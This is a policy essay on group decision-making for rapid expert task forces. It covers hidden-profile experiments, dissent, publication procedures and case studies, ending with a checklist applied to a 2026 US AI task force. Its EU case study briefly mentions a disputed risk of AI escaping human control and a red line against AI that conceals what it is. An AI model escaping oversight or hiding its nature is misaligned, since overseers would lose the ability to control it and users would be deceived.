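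Groups usually fail to find the best option when the information they need is spread among their members. In the first experiment on such tasks, known as hidden profiles, Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to pick the best candidate for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the information was spread among them. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, cite a 2007 review that estimated that between zero and 30% of groups solve hidden profiles. They also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups often fail to share what each member knows.

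### Why a fact that only one member knows gets lost

Stasser and Titus explained the failures with a sampling model, in which members mention only some of what they know. Suppose *n* members know a fact and each mentions it with probability *p*. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the fact comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A shorter meeting leaves each person less time to speak, which probably lowers *p*. The table shows the effect of halving *p*.

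| Members who know the fact | Chance it comes up if *p* = 0.3 | Chance if *p* = 0.15 | Proportion of the chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 28% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 17% |

When *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance of being mentioned drops slightly more, in percentage points, for a fact all ten members know than for a fact only one member knows. But the shared fact still comes up four times out of five, while the fact known to one member usually goes unmentioned. If a group of ten has 10 facts that everyone knows and 20 that are each known to only one member, it will mention on average about 10 shared facts and 6 unshared ones when *p* is 0.3, and about 8 shared and 3 unshared when *p* is 0.15.

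The loss is much worse when a conclusion depends on several facts that are each known to only one member. If a group needs three such facts from three different members, its chance of hearing all three is 2.7% at the higher value of *p* and 0.3% at the lower.

These calculations assume that every member is equally likely to mention every fact, and that one person's decision to speak does not affect another's. Stasser and Titus expected people to argue mainly for the option they already preferred, so a fact that only one member knows is less likely to be mentioned than the formula implies if it contradicts that member's opinion. But a specialist who realises that nobody else knows something may be more likely to mention it. The formula also doesn't include time, so the fall from 0.3 to 0.15 only illustrates what a shorter meeting might do.

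In *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, Cruz (1994) proposed a different model, in which members first raise facts that support their opinion and later raise those that count against it. A group that stopped early would mainly miss the opposing facts. Cruz therefore predicted that longer discussions would produce more accurate decisions, but they did not. As Cruz also predicted, groups of four whose members had only 38% of the information in common were more accurate than groups of eight, or groups with 67% in common. A task force of ten could try splitting into two groups of five for its first discussion of a difficult question.

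Members may also hear a fact without using it. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then the record of a discussion in which every fact had come up. The participants still hardly ever found the best answer, probably because people judge new facts by whether they fit the opinion they already have. A chair therefore has to get facts that only one member knows mentioned before the members settle on a view.

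### Experiments with hurried groups

Bowman tested the effect of hurry on 118 groups. Some could enter a prize draw only if they were among the fastest to choose the better drug. The others only had to choose the better drug, and the experimenter told them to take their time. About 27% of the hurried groups chose it (16 of 60), compared with 45% of the others (26 of 58). The hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average and the others for almost twelve. Members of hurried groups also reported spending more of the discussion on facts that everyone already had.

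The size of the effect seemed to depend on whether members could look at their information while they talked:

| What members had during the discussion | Hurried groups that chose correctly | Unhurried groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memory | 19% | 20% |
| Their sheets | 23% | 45% |
| Their sheets, with the facts that only they knew underlined | 43% | 71% |

Each figure comes from between 14 and 30 groups, too few to show reliably that time pressure did more harm in one row than in another. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), which Bowman and Wittenbaum published later, also reports that unhurried groups did better, particularly when they could consult their information. A plausible explanation is that extra time does little to help people who have forgotten the facts.

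Bowman had predicted that hurry would help. In a 1999 experiment with a similar drug task, Kelly and Karau had found that hurry improved decisions when every member had all the information, but made them worse when members leaned mildly towards the wrong drug. When members leaned strongly towards the wrong drug, hurry seemed to help, though not to a statistically significant degree. Bowman thought the method might explain these results. Kelly and Karau had asked the hurried groups to imagine a stressful job in which they would report to the company's president, which may have made them more careful, and none of the groups had felt much time pressure anyway.

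Karau found in a doctoral thesis, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, that time pressure led to poorer decisions, but only when the members' initial information strongly favoured the wrong drug. This agrees with Bowman's result, since Bowman's students also strongly preferred the wrong drug at the start. Two of the three experiments therefore suggest that time pressure does harm when everyone starts with the same firm and mistaken view. A task force also most needs discussion in that situation, because a vote at the start would give the wrong answer.

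Karau and Kelly suggested that people in a hurry concentrate on whatever seems most important. That helps if they have picked the right things, and moderate pressure may stop a group from drifting. Bowman pointed out that this theory can explain almost any result after the fact, since it does not predict which facts a group will find important.

Hurrying may also make disagreement less likely. Bowman cites earlier experiments in which people under time pressure deferred more to their leader, shared speaking time less equally, or declared agreement sooner.

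Other studies found that time pressure did no harm. Bowman mentions mock juries that reached decisions in much the same way under different time limits, and product development teams whose products were no worse when the teams were short of time. In another experiment, people who met sitting down talked for longer than people who met standing up, but made no better decisions. In *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, Moore and Tenney (2012) reviewed research on groups and concluded that time pressure generally lowers the quality of their work, but that each extra hour improves it less than the one before. A convener will therefore probably gain more from adding a second meeting on a difficult question than from adding a tenth.

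The harm may also depend on who is in the group. *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, 2022) found, in an experiment with 142 teams of four, that perceived time pressure hurt mixed-gender teams more than single-gender teams because members of mixed teams withdrew from the work. A convener who appoints a varied group could lose some of the benefit of that variety if meetings are hurried.

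Bowman's prize rewarded groups for stopping early, and most of them did, although they were free to continue. But a task force's deadline only sets the latest time at which the group can stop. If a task force has set aside two hours for a question, it can use the full two hours, as long as the chair does not treat an early finish as a success.

### Which remedies have worked

Giving members the facts in writing has the best support. Across hurried and unhurried groups, 57% of Bowman's groups with underlined sheets chose correctly, against 34% with ordinary sheets and 19% relying on memory. Hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with ordinary ones, so underlining may help as much as the extra eight minutes. Karau also found that labelling the facts known to only one member made groups mention more of them and decide better.

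Writing down the facts also helps people working alone. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, participants who listed and organised all the information were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option. Medvec, Berger and colleagues recommend in *Is a meeting worth the time* that executives collect information from members privately during a meeting, to bring out facts that only one member knows and facts that contradict the favoured view.

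Written opinions need more care. In experiments reported by The Psychologist, participants who first heard which candidate the other members preferred were worse at using the group's information to find the best one, and a memory test suggested that they had paid less attention to it. A chair who opens by asking for everyone's position to save time may therefore make the rest of the discussion less useful.

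This is also the best argument for having the chair speak last. The experiments concerned members' preferences in general, not the chair's in particular, but if hurried members defer to their leader, the chair's opinion is probably the most damaging one to hear early. The chair should still contribute facts. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, leaders, experts and people of high status raise unshared information more than other members do, so a completely silent chair could deprive the group of some of it.

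Sincere disagreement helps as well. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to hire a pilot from four candidates. They first recorded each student's preference, then put together groups that agreed or disagreed. All 19 groups with complete information chose the best candidate. The results for the hidden profile were:

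| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The second row is the most useful to a convener, who cannot know in advance which expert is right, because even a mistaken dissenter improved the group's chances. Groups with some disagreement mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% for groups that agreed from the start. In one group that agreed, members mentioned no facts and only told each other whom they preferred before making their choice.

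However, groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues set no time limit, although they prompted any group still undecided after 45 minutes, so their experiment does not show that dissent would help as much under a tight deadline. The earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement, but their attempt to create it only partly worked.

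Results for assigned dissent are mixed. A devil's advocate is a member the chair asks to argue against the favoured option, whatever their own opinion. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the article, the benefit may shrink when members' initial information is more misleading. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques have improved decisions in other research, but suspect that some of the improvement may come from the structure these techniques give discussions.

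They also cite experiments, including one by Nemeth, Rogers and Brown (2001), in which people exposed to dissenting opinions produced better and more creative solutions on their own. Reading a dissenting opinion may not have the same effect as arguing with the person who holds it. On a task force, a sincere dissenter has probably already looked for evidence, while a devil's advocate appointed that morning has to improvise.

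Red teams, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, are harder to assess because the nearest experimental evidence is on devil's advocates. A red team comes from outside the group and has time to study a plan, so it could bring in facts that no group member had, which a devil's advocate from within the group usually cannot do. A rapid group should use a red team only if the team can start work before the debate begins.

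### Do experts behave like students?

Coffeng and colleagues gave a hidden-profile task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who had professional training and experience of deciding in groups. Groups of three had 15 minutes to choose the best of three candidates for a management job. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose correctly, about as poor a result as that of the student groups in the first hidden-profile experiment. When two or three members had preferred the same candidate before the discussion, the group chose that candidate 83% of the time.

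About half the groups used one of two procedures. In one, each member drew a card and had to present the candidate named on it. In the other, the group filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses for all the candidates. Three of the 21 groups that used a procedure chose the right candidate, compared with five of the 21 that didn't. But the procedures made people feel they had weighed the arguments better. A task force could easily adopt a similar method and find its meetings more satisfying without giving better advice.

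This failure seems to conflict with the good results for listing facts. One difference is that the board members had to fill in the table from memory, because they had handed in their information sheets before the discussion. Nor had anyone explicitly told them that other members had different information, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students this. When exactly one member of a board group initially preferred the best candidate, the group chose that candidate in only 2 of 16 cases, far less often than student groups with such a member did. The tasks and the time available also differed, so telling members that their information differs may not explain the gap, but a chair can easily do it.

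Expertise alone evidently does not prevent these failures, but a task force should be less prone to them than a laboratory group. Its members can read each other's papers, check a disputed fact overnight and change their minds between meetings. They usually know who is an expert on what, and Bowman cites research in which groups shared more of the facts known to only one member when members knew each other's specialities. A good specialist also knows which facts matter, while the laboratory tasks give all facts roughly equal weight.

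Other differences could make matters worse. Experts may have defended an opinion in public for years, and some have employers who care about the result. Policy questions also rarely have a right answer that one member can prove to the others. Researchers design hidden profiles so that the facts all members share are misleading, so their results show how badly groups do in such cases but not how often real groups face them.

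The experiments are therefore a better guide to a single meeting than to a whole inquiry. They apply most directly to a late session in which tired members have an hour to settle a recommendation and no time to look anything up. A chair can reasonably conclude from them that facts known to only one member need a deliberate effort to bring out, and that early agreement is a poor reason to stop discussion. Bowman's figures don't show that a 120-day group is 18 percentage points less likely to be right than one with a year.

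### A procedure for a two-hour meeting

The following procedure is for a group of ten with one important question to settle. Its main steps are based on the experiments above, but nobody has tested them in this combination.

Two days before the meeting, each member sends the staff up to three facts that colleagues may not know, with a source for each. Members also privately tell one staff member which option they currently prefer, and that person keeps the preferences confidential, even from the chair. The staff put the facts on one sheet, arranged by option, and label any fact that only one person sent with that person's name.

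| Minutes | What the group does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The chair reminds members that they have different information, and everyone reads the sheet | Tests of labelled sheets |
| 10–45 | Members explain their marked facts, about a minute each, without saying which option they prefer | Tests in which hearing preferences early did harm |
| 45–50 | Everyone writes down a preference, and the staff reveal them all at once | Judgment |
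| 50–95 | Members in the minority speak first, and the others question them | The experiment on sincere dissent |
| 95–110 | The chair gives an opinion, and the group words its finding | Indirect evidence that hurried members defer to a leader |
| 110–120 | Members write down any objection that remains | Judgment |

Ten members can send at most 30 facts, and thirty-five minutes is enough time for all of them. If the meeting has to be shorter, the chair should remove a question from the agenda before cutting this part. When a decision depends on a fact, a second person should also have read the source and be able to raise it. In the sampling model, this increases its chance of being mentioned from 30% to 51%.

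If the preferences all agree at minute 50, the staff member compares them with members' earlier private preferences. If someone has changed their mind, the chair asks which fact persuaded them. If everyone agreed from the beginning, the group cannot tell on its own whether it is wrong. The student groups whose members all started out wrong succeeded only 7% of the time.

The best response is to postpone the decision by a few days and invite someone who sincerely disagrees. The staff will already know of such people from the consultation replies, which they finish reading just before the debate begins. The 15 days allow time for a second meeting. If nobody suitable is free, the chair can appoint a member as devil's advocate, give them at least a day to prepare, and choose a different person each time so that the group does not come to see one member as a nuisance.

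A group that is ready to agree after 20 minutes should still go through the rest of the marked facts. Among the Dutch board members, groups that finished sooner were more confident in their choice but no more likely to be right.

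## Recording dissent and publishing the advice

Members write down any remaining objections at the end of the two-hour meeting. The minister learns of them only if the published advice includes them, and how much the minister learns depends on how the group chooses to present them.

### Six ways to record a disagreement

The times in this table are rough estimates for a group of ten.

| Form | What a minister learns | Time it takes | How people can misuse it |
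|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only what the group recommends | None to write, but perhaps days to agree on the wording | A chair can present a narrow majority as agreement |
| "Some members" | That somebody disagreed | Minutes | A chair can make four opponents sound like one |
| Attributed votes | How many disagreed, and who | Under an hour for each disputed recommendation | Employers and lobbyists can put pressure on named members |
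| Signed reservation | Who rejects which recommendation, with a short reason | About a day for each writer | Members can please an employer or a movement without offering an alternative |
| Minority report | A full alternative case, with evidence | A week or more | A member whose employer supplies staff can write far more than one who works alone |
| Separate reports by each member | Every member's own view | No negotiation, but everyone has to write and somebody has to compare the results | Officials can quote the report they like best |

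SAGE's minutes used the first form, and the *International AI Safety Report* handles disagreements among its advisers the same way. Canada's AI task force used the last form, and critics then disputed whether the official summary of its 32 reports was fair.

When some members disagree with a recommendation, the group's report is much more useful if it gives their number and their reason. "Three of the ten members opposed licensing because small companies could not afford it" is still quick to read, and the minister can then check whether small companies could afford a licence.

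Nordic commissions of inquiry allow signed reservations. Comparing how often short and long commissions publish them would be an easy but rough first test of whether deadlines discourage dissent.

### Three printed dissents in Britain

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government set up a committee of inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and it reported in 1984. *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, a summary of its work, describes three signed dissents at the end of the report:

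| Subject | What the majority recommended | What the dissenters wanted | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | A ban on surrogacy services | Surrogacy under licence from a new authority | 2 |
| Embryo research | Research up to 14 days after fertilisation | No experiments on any human embryo | 3 |
| Creating embryos for research | Permission, within the same limit | Research only on spare embryos from IVF | 4 |

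Eight people signed at least one of these, and Wendy Greengross signed two. A vote for or against the whole report would have grouped people who rejected all embryo research with people who objected only to one source of embryos.

The dissents also showed where the committee agreed. In a House of Lords debate in October 1984, Lord Ennals pointed out that the members had been unanimous on 63 recommendations (Hansard, 1984). The minister, Lord Glenarthur, said the government was consulting the public until the end of the year because the committee had divided over research and surrogacy.

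The consultation was a sensible precaution. In February 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop experiments on IVF embryos (Hammond-Browning, 2015, *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*). Three committee members had taken the same position, and a minister who had seen only the majority's recommendation would have had much less warning of this opposition.

The bill did not become law, and in 1990 Parliament passed an act that closely followed the majority's advice. The dissent identified the main dispute but did not predict the outcome. Hammond-Browning attributes the six-year delay to a struggle between religious groups and scientists, which would probably have happened however the committee had presented its views.

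Warnock's committee had about two years, so a hurried group might not be as open. But members can write a short dissent in a few days if they know in advance that the group will print it.

### Four dismissals in Canada

Canada's Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies covered similar subjects and had twice as long. It began in October 1989 under Patricia Baird, a medical geneticist, and reported in November 1993, after the government extended its deadline twice.

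Four commissioners, Maureen McTeer, Louise Vandelac, Martin Hébert and Bruce Hatfield, wanted to know how the commission was setting its research agenda, spending its budget and awarding its contracts. They repeatedly asked for meetings without the staff, and Baird refused. They then stayed away from meetings, which left the commission without a quorum. Prime Minister Brian Mulroney responded by appointing two more commissioners.

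On 6 December 1991, the four sued Baird and the government, claiming that she was acting alone and had shut them out of every important decision. The government dismissed them ten days later, leaving five commissioners. The official reason was to protect the commission's "continued viability".

Lack of time cannot explain the dismissals, since the commission still had almost two years to run. A right to publish a minority report would not have helped the four, because they wanted information and a say in the research long before there was a text to disagree with. The new appointments had already made valid meetings possible, which weakens the argument that the government's decision was needed for the commission to finish its work.

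The commission did print a dissent. Miller Chenier (1994), in *Reproductive Technologies*, reports that one commissioner disagreed with the final report in six areas and wanted more caution with some technologies. The dissent appeared in the fourth part of the 1,275-page report, along with the glossary and appendices. Only someone who was still a commissioner at the end could have a dissent printed.

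The government dismissed four dissenting commissioners, but their criticisms still became public. Two of them, McTeer and Vandelac, contributed to a book attacking the commission, and the book came out before the report did. The National Action Committee on the Status of Women, which had campaigned for the commission, urged its member groups to boycott it. The report lost credibility with many of the people who had asked for it.

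### How the EU's "red lines" disappeared

The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members and spent about nine months on its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019. A rapid task force gets less time than that, but this group was still short of time. In November 2018, it stopped work on its next task, recommendations on law and investment, because members feared the guidelines would be late.

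For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, said that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed four: autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger said that industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

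Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta.

She did respond to the wider criticism. The Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* reports that she considered the group's work balanced and not favourable to industry. She said that Europe had to avoid both misuse of AI and harm to innovation. Microsoft, which DigitalEurope represented in the group, had commented publicly on the draft and preferred the term "concerns" to "red lines".

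Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from industry, including lobbyists, out of 52, and only four experts in ethics. Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the European Commission, put the final membership at 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. Neither count gives industry a majority, so the deletion presumably needed the support or consent of other members. The guidelines don't show how many of them objected.

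Metzinger had a stake in the dispute, because he had helped write the text that the group rejected. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment but had worked with him on some of the unused text. Pachl's account is better support, although she too had lost the argument. In an article that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world.

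The deadline probably did not cause the deletion. The December 2018 draft already described the disputed uses as "critical concerns", about four months before publication. In March 2019, Metzinger (2019) presented slides stating that no non-negotiable red lines were left. Anyone who wanted to write a dissent had several weeks after that, more time than a 120-day group can offer.

A second dispute was about long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control. Metzinger considered these very unlikely but wanted the guidelines to mention them. According to Klöver and Fanta, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Virginia Dignum, who later criticized the UN panel, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. Klöver and Fanta quote no reply from either. The group removed the section and wrote in a footnote that "some of us" thought such risks possible, while "many others"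 found them unrealistic.

Including the footnote was more honest than omitting the disagreement, but readers can't tell from it whether the split was, say, 5 to 47 or 20 to 32. Its only argument for either side is the word "unrealistic". A signed paragraph from each side would have served readers better. It might also have made the threat to withdraw unnecessary, because nobody would have had to sign an opinion they did not hold.

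If a member threatens to resign with months left, the chair can look for a compromise, or accept the resignation and explain it, but in the final week the quickest solution is to give way.

### Whether governments need a united group

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that governments need to know which policies are technically feasible and backed by research, and that a broad scientific consensus is a better guide to this than scattered papers. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise the work of building that consensus through a standing group, debates and surveys of researchers.

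British embryo research supports his argument to some extent. Hammond-Browning credits the change in Parliament between 1985 and 1990 partly to a united front among scientists, while their religious opponents were increasingly divided. Ministers can also use a split among their advisers as an excuse to do nothing. A rule that members must try to agree also makes them answer each other's objections, which they might not do if each could publish a separate opinion.

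However, these benefits depend on the members actually agreeing. Suppose that each of ten members has a 60% chance of being right about a factual question, independently of the others, and that the minister has no prior opinion. If all ten agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If they split six to four, the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4)^2, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

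If a report uses only the phrase "the group concluded", the minister can't tell whether the experts were unanimous or split six to four. Experts share training and sources, so even a unanimous group deserves less confidence than the 98% calculated for independent experts. The difference still matters when a policy is expensive or hard to reverse, because a minister who knows about a split might choose a trial.

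Seeking consensus can also leave out the most worrying possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC reports favour expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because scientists can agree on those, and may play down extreme ones. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A group that prints only what everyone accepts will therefore tend to omit the risks a government may most need to hear about.

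Bommasani recommends learning from the IPCC, which in his account does not force agreement. IPCC authors seek consensus through discussion rather than voting. When they cannot reach it, they describe the alternative interpretations, use standard terms for how likely each finding is, and attach comments from dissenting authors or reviewers. An AI research body that followed this model would publish its consensus and its dissents together.

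That seems the best arrangement for a task force too. Members should try to agree, but only until a date they know in advance. Even when they disagree, they can often agree on things like which test would show who is right, and Bommasani suggests looking for this kind of common ground.

### A dissent procedure for 120 days

The following rules fit the 120-day schedule, which sets aside days 99 to 108 for the members' final reading. Nobody has tested them together, but each deals with a problem from the cases above.

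1. **Reserve the space on day 5.** Each member gets 600 words, which they can divide between subjects or pool with others. If all ten members used the full amount, the report would grow by 6,000 words, or about 12 pages. In a group as large as the EU's, the same allowance would produce more than 31,000 words, so a group of that size should accept only joint dissents.
2. **Ask for early warnings on day 70.** When the full draft is ready, members tell a staff member which recommendations they expect to oppose. The chair gets a list of subjects without names, and can use the revision period to look for a compromise.
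3. **Freeze the text on day 98.** After that, the group changes only factual errors and passages that a dissent shows to be wrong.
4. **Collect dissents by noon on day 105.** This is three days before sign-off. The majority can answer each one in up to 200 words or change its recommendation, in which case the dissenter can revise or withdraw the text.
5. **Keep the chair's hands off it.** Staff check dissents for confidential information, libel and wrong references. They can suggest corrections, but the chair can't shorten, soften or move a dissent.
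6. **Print the disagreement beside the recommendation.** The summary gives the number of members who disagreed and the page of their reasons, so that readers don't have to find them after a glossary.
7. **Survey the members on day 108.** Staff ask everyone privately whether they agree with each recommendation, and publish the totals. If three members disagree in private and only one has signed a dissent, readers know that something kept the other two quiet.

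With twenty recommendations, the survey takes each member a few minutes. If groups with different deadlines all used it, researchers could test whether short deadlines suppress dissent.

Members who leave early also need protection. The terms of reference should state that the convener cannot dismiss anyone for disagreeing and must publish a reason for any dismissal. A member who resigns or is dismissed can still publish their 600 words. All members should have the same access to the budget, the research contracts and the evidence, since the Canadian dispute began over such access. A member who threatens to resign can explain why in print but cannot veto what the others write.

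Signing a dissent can be risky. Scientists who advised on COVID-19 received abuse, and a member may not want to contradict their employer in public. A member with a good reason should be able to dissent anonymously, with a staff member confirming that the text comes from someone in the group. But the minister then cannot judge the writer's expertise or interests, so anonymity should be the exception.

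The drawback of this procedure is that members who know they can publish their own opinion have less reason to compromise, and some may use the space to win attention. Warnock's majority was looking for a compromise, and the 14-day limit might have been harder to reach if everyone had begun drafting a dissent in the first month. Members can therefore reserve space early but don't write anything until the text is final.

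### Recording what officials changed

Officials usually see a draft before the public does, and for good reasons, since they can correct errors about existing law or warn that a recommendation would reveal a secret. But they can also ask for weaker wording, and readers of the final text cannot tell which of these happened. Someone reading only the EU's guidelines, for example, could not learn that the group had once drafted red lines.

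The group should therefore save a copy of the draft on the day officials receive it, ideally day 71, when it also goes to the outside reviewers. From then on, staff keep a table of every change of substance that an official asks for. An imaginary entry might read:

| Day | Who asked | Draft | Final text | Reason given | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | Finance ministry | "Companies must report serious incidents" | "Companies should be encouraged to report serious incidents" | Cost to small firms | Accepted by 6 votes to 4 |

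The group publishes this table with its report, leaving out changes to spelling and layout. The table should include the requests the group refused, because a long list of refusals is good evidence of independence. If describing a change would reveal something secret, the entry can give only the date, the department and the general reason.

The IPCC allows governments even more influence. Bommasani describes how they edit its summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. A rapid group has no time for line-by-line editing, but it can copy the veto by letting officials propose changes and having its members decide whether to accept them.

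### Publishing the evidence and the minutes

Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field sent evidence to Warnock's committee, and members of the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. Hammond-Browning found that the government had never published any of it. She could locate only the organisations' submissions, in the House of Commons Library, and by 2014 the library had misplaced most of those. The committee's conclusions still form the basis of British law, but researchers can no longer properly check how far they followed from the evidence.

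A 120-day group can avoid this by publishing each submission online once it has checked it for personal details, and all of them by the day it reports. It should also deposit a copy with a national library or archive, because its own website may be taken down soon after the group disbands. Contributors who need confidentiality can ask for it, and the group should publish how many did and which findings rely on their evidence.

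A task force should publish minutes within two weeks of each meeting. That gives members time to correct mistakes and still lets outsiders comment before the group settles its text. The minutes need to list who attended, the options discussed, the main arguments for and against each, and what the members decided. They don't need to attribute remarks to individuals, since that would make people more cautious and could expose them to abuse.

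The government should publish the task force's report within a week of receiving it, even if it has no response ready. In 1984, British ministers published Warnock's report without delay and then asked for comments. When a government waits to publish the advice and its response together, as Britain did with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, nobody outside government can comment on the advice before ministers have decided how to respond.

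### A dated response to every recommendation

Canada's commission on reproductive technologies made 293 recommendations. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies* records that in 1995 the health minister asked for a voluntary moratorium on nine practices, which many considered inadequate. The government first tried to pass a law in 1996, and Parliament passed one in March 2004, more than ten years after the report. The difficulty of the subject and the failure of the first attempts at a law contributed to the delay, as did the commission's troubles.

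Two ethicists from the EU's expert group made a similar complaint. After the ethics guidelines, the group made 33 recommendations on policy and investment, according to the European Commission. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two months later, the two ethicists argued in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

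A government can reject advice, but people should be able to find out that it did. The terms of reference should commit it to a written response within 60 days, or before the decision that the advice was meant to inform if that comes sooner. For each recommendation, the response states:

- whether the government accepts it, accepts part of it, rejects it or has not decided;
- the reason, including the evidence for any factual disagreement with the group;
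- who is responsible for carrying it out, and by what date;
- if the government has not decided, the date by which it will.

Sixty days would be tight for 293 recommendations but is reasonable for the twenty or so that a rapid group might make. "Accepts in principle" should not be an option, because it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

The government's response should also cover any alternative that dissenting members propose. If four members wanted a licence and six wanted a voluntary code, a government that accepts the code should explain why it rejected the licence. Officials would have to write another paragraph, but it would be harder for a minister to claim later that the experts offered only one option.

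A rapid task force has disbanded by the time the response to its advice is due, so it cannot complain if none arrives. The convener should name a parliamentary committee or the national auditor to receive the response, publish it, and check after a year which promised actions have been carried out.

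## A checklist for judging a rapid task force, applied to a current case

Outsiders can start judging a rapid task force well before it reports, because many of the documents that show good procedure are due in the first few weeks. The twelve checks below collect the standards for each stage of the work. Checks 1 to 8 suit any deadline, even two weeks. Checks 9 to 12 need at least the number of days given in brackets.

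The last column shows the strongest kind of evidence behind each check. "Official evaluation" means an inquiry, ombudsman or similar body examined real cases, and "judgement" means the check seems sensible but nobody has tested it.

| No. | Check | Public document that shows it | Warning sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leader, the deadline and the recipient of the advice are public | Announcement | Nobody can say who will receive the report | Judgement |
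| 2 | The full mandate is public and names the decision that the advice is for | Terms of reference or charter | Outsiders know the questions only from interviews | Official evaluation |
| 3 | The group lists the risks it left out, with reasons | Omitted-risk log | A risk disappears between two versions without comment | Single case |
| 4 | The convener looked beyond familiar people | Note on how the convener chose each member | Most members have the same kind of employer | Official evaluation |
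| 5 | Members' interests are public, and people with a stake do not word the conclusions | Declarations and a recusal rule | Members declare their interests only in private | Official evaluation |
| 6 | Members share what they know before they say what they prefer | Minutes or a note on method | Members agree early and stop talking | Experiment, mostly on students |
| 7 | Each main finding comes with a level of confidence and the range of estimates | Final report | A single average with no range | Official evaluation |
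| 8 | Readers can see what officials changed and which recommendations the government accepts | Table of changes and a dated response | The advice and the response come out together | Judgement |
| 9 | Anyone can answer published questions (30 days) | Questions, replies and a list of the groups that staff called | The group hears only from organisations it invited | Official evaluation; the 30 days are a judgement |
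| 10 | Staff document how they searched for evidence (30 days, during the consultation) | Search method and list of sources | Key claims rest on one company's report | Experiment, in medicine |
| 11 | Outsiders review a full draft (14 days) | The draft and the reviewers' names | Reviewers saw only a summary | Single case |
| 12 | Members read the final text and can print a dissent (10 days) | Dissents and the number who disagreed | "The group concluded", with no numbers | Official evaluation; the 10 days are a judgement |

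A group with less than about two months cannot pass all of the last four items, but a short deadline does not excuse failing any of the first eight.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the American task force with the 120-day deadline. He calls it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All six are government officials, so outside expertise has to come from the group's scientific advisers and from consultation.

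Trump wants the group to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Fortune reported that Trump promised the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and critical infrastructure providers.

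The group adopted its charter on 15 October, so it has until about 12 February 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes the structure the group agreed that day. Michael's committee will design a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Kupor's committee deals with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's with law enforcement and responsibility.

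The group also commissioned the risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a standing body that advises on "strengthening American leadership in science and technology" (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). The report's three areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. David Sacks, one of the council's two co-chairs, leads the study.

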